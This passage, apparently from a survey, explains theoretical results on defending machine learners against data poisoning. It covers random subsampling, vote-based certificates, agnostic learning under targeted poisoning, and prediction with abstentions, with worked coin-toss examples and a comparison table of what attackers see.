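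Against the weaker attackers, the learner again trains on a random part of the data. If the attacker changes *b* of the *m* examples, the learner trains on a random √(*m*/*b*) of the *m*, and the chance that any of those are poisoned is at most √(*b*/*m*). With a million examples and 100 poisoned ones, the learner would train on only 100 examples and avoid all the poison at least 99% of the time.

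Against attackers who know the seed, Gao and colleagues instead use a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, much like Levine and Feizi's defence. The vote also gives a certificate for each prediction, but the resulting rule may not belong to the learner's original class of rules. Both guarantees require the poisoned share of the data to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

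*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) is about an attacker who always controls a fixed share ρ of the training data. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that if some rule in the learner's class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is of order *d*ρ, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class, and a deterministic learner can achieve it. They also proved that if no rule fits perfectly, which theorists call the agnostic case, an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%.

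For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 coin tosses and must predict one more, which the attacker already knows. If the coin is fair, no learner can be right more than half the time. Now suppose the learner predicts whichever face came up more often, and the attacker can change 2% of the tosses, or 200. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so 200 changes are almost always enough to give the wrong face the majority. The learner is then wrong more than 99.99% of the time. Any other deterministic rule has the same weakness for a coin with some other bias, unless the rule ignores the tosses.

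Now let the learner take the majority among 51 tosses picked at random. The attacker can lower the share of heads from 50% to 48%, which lowers the chance of a majority for heads among the 51 from 50% to about 39%. The learner is therefore wrong about 61% of the time. Using a single random toss would bring this down to 52%, but it would make the learner worse at predicting biased coins. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it would be wrong 42% of the time even without an attack, compared with 30% for always predicting heads. The best compromise uses about 1/ρ tosses and has an excess error of order √ρ. (Excess error is the error above that of the best rule on clean data.)

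No learner can do much better. As the coin's bias rises from about √ρ below 50% to about √ρ above it, the learner must switch from mostly predicting tails to mostly predicting heads, or its error would be too high even without an attack. Somewhere in that range, shifting the bias by ρ must change the learner's prediction with a probability of order √ρ, and the attacker can exploit that.

For a class with VC dimension *d*, think of *d* different coins. The attacker can spend its whole budget on the one in the test case, so ρ becomes *d*ρ. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error is, up to logarithmic factors,

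√(*d*ρ)

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of examples the attacker controls grows with the dataset. With the paper's constants, the upper bound is below 100% only when *d*ρ is less than about four in a million, so it establishes the rate but gives no useful figure for a real system.

The learner that achieves this rate first uses a small random part of the data to build a finite list of candidate rules. It then picks one at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's error on the remaining examples grows. Changing a share ρ of the remaining examples changes each rule's error by at most ρ, so the probabilities can't change much. This method of random selection is also a standard tool in differential privacy.

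### When the attacker sees the random bits

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the attacker sees the learner's random bits, provided the learner uses them in a particular way. This is surprising because a learner with known bits is deterministic.

For each test case, the learner calculates *q*, the probability that the original randomised learner would predict heads. It then draws one random number *r* between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if *r* is at most *q*. Suppose that the correct answer is heads and the attacker can see *r*. In the coin example, the attacker can lower *q* from 0.5 to 0.39, so it succeeds only if *r* is above 0.39. That happens 61% of the time, as before. If the attacker had instead seen which 51 tosses the learner would use, it could have changed their majority every time. A random number that selects examples shows the attacker which ones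 to corrupt, but *r* is used only to choose the prediction.

The coin's bias must also be fixed before anyone draws *r*. Otherwise, an attacker could see *r*, choose a coin with *q* almost equal to *r*, and always change the prediction.

In principle, the same construction works for the training order. Let *q* be the share of all possible shuffles after which the trained model gives a particular yes-or-no answer. In the inequality from the first section, the quantity for an attacker who sees the learner's random choice then equals the quantity for an attacker who doesn't. The drawback is that finding *q* takes a separate training run for every shuffle. A learner could estimate *q* from fewer runs, but an attacker who knew those shuffles could tailor its poison to them, as it can with known subsamples in bagging.

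### Learners that may decline to answer

Yu and Blanchard (2026) return to streams in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. At each step, the learner receives an input, predicts its label or abstains, and then receives the label, which is always correct. Some inputs are independent draws from a distribution unknown to the learner, and the attacker may insert any number of others. The goal is to limit both wrong predictions and abstentions on genuine inputs. Abstentions on inserted inputs aren't penalized.

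If a learner trying to find a threshold on the real line must label every input, an attacker can defeat it by bisection, placing each new input where the correct label is still uncertain. A learner that can abstain avoids all wrong predictions by doing so whenever an input falls between the largest number known to be below the threshold and the smallest known to be above it. The *t*-th genuine input falls in this gap with a probability of at most 2/*t*, so the learner abstains on an average of at most 28 of the first million genuine inputs. Inserted inputs only narrow the gap, even if the attacker adapts to everything it has seen.

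Other classes are harder. Yu and Blanchard treat two attackers separately. The oblivious one fixes its inserted inputs and their positions in advance, and the adaptive one may react to all earlier predictions and genuine inputs. Against the oblivious attacker, for any class with VC dimension *d* and any α between 0 and 1/3, their algorithm makes at most about

*T*^(3α) wrong predictions and *d*² *T*^(1−α) wrong abstentions

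in *T* steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. At α = 1/4, both numbers grow as *T*^(3/4), so both error rates fall towards zero. They fall slowly: once the logarithms are back in, the bound on abstentions is smaller than *T* only for streams longer than about half a billion steps, even with *d* = 1.

Yu and Blanchard prove similar bounds against the adaptive attacker only for classes with extra structure, including linear classifiers. Their algorithm uses past inputs to estimate how often genuine inputs would still be ambiguous, and an adaptive attacker can choose its insertions to distort these estimates. For linear classifiers, the number of different situations the attacker can create grows only polynomially, so the learner can guard against all of them at once. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's ln *N* term serves the same purpose in sampling.

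Whether an algorithm can do this for every class with a finite VC dimension remains open. Nobody has shown that adaptive attackers do substantially more harm here, and they don't for classes with VC dimension 1. Yu and Blanchard prove that even an oblivious attacker can force at least *T*^α/32 wrong predictions or *T*^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions for some class with VC dimension 1. Goel and colleagues had already matched those rates against adaptive attackers in 2023, up to a logarithmic factor.

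### Who sees what, before which choice

These results seem to disagree about whether seeing more helps an attacker, but they concern different things that it might see.

| Problem | What the stronger attacker sees before it acts | What it still can't see or choose | What the extra sight costs the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling a stream | Which earlier items the learner kept | The next draw | Littlestone dimension replaces VC dimension |
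| Training on a random part of a dataset | All the clean data | Which part the learner will use | A polynomial factor in sample size |
| One targeted prediction | The random bits, as well as the data and test case | It can't choose the distribution to suit the bits | Nothing, if the learner uses its bits as described |
| Prediction with abstentions | Earlier predictions and genuine inputs | Genuine inputs still to come | At most a logarithmic factor for VC dimension 1; unknown in general |

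The sampling result and the equivalence theorem differ mainly in when the learner makes its draws. In the stream, the learner makes a draw after each item, so the attacker can use that draw to choose the next item. If the learner stored the whole stream and sampled it only at the end, the attacker could not react to the draws, and a sample size based on the VC dimension would be enough again.

Limiting what the attacker sees can also work as a defense. An attacker who sees only a system's answers, and not which items it kept, has to infer the random draws from those answers. Woodruff and Zhou describe how differential privacy can limit what the answers reveal about those draws.

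The guarantees in the first two rows of the table fail against an order-aware attacker, who knows every random draw. Only the targeted-prediction guarantee still holds, because the learner averages over all its possible draws instead of relying on one.

The equivalence theorem doesn't apply to a learner that updates its model on each example as it arrives, because there is no moment when all the data are final but the random draws haven't been made. The learner could create such moments by collecting data in blocks and sampling or shuffling each block only after it closes. As with periodic retraining, the attacker could then react only between blocks. Larger blocks would give the attacker fewer chances to react, but the learner would take longer to use new data.
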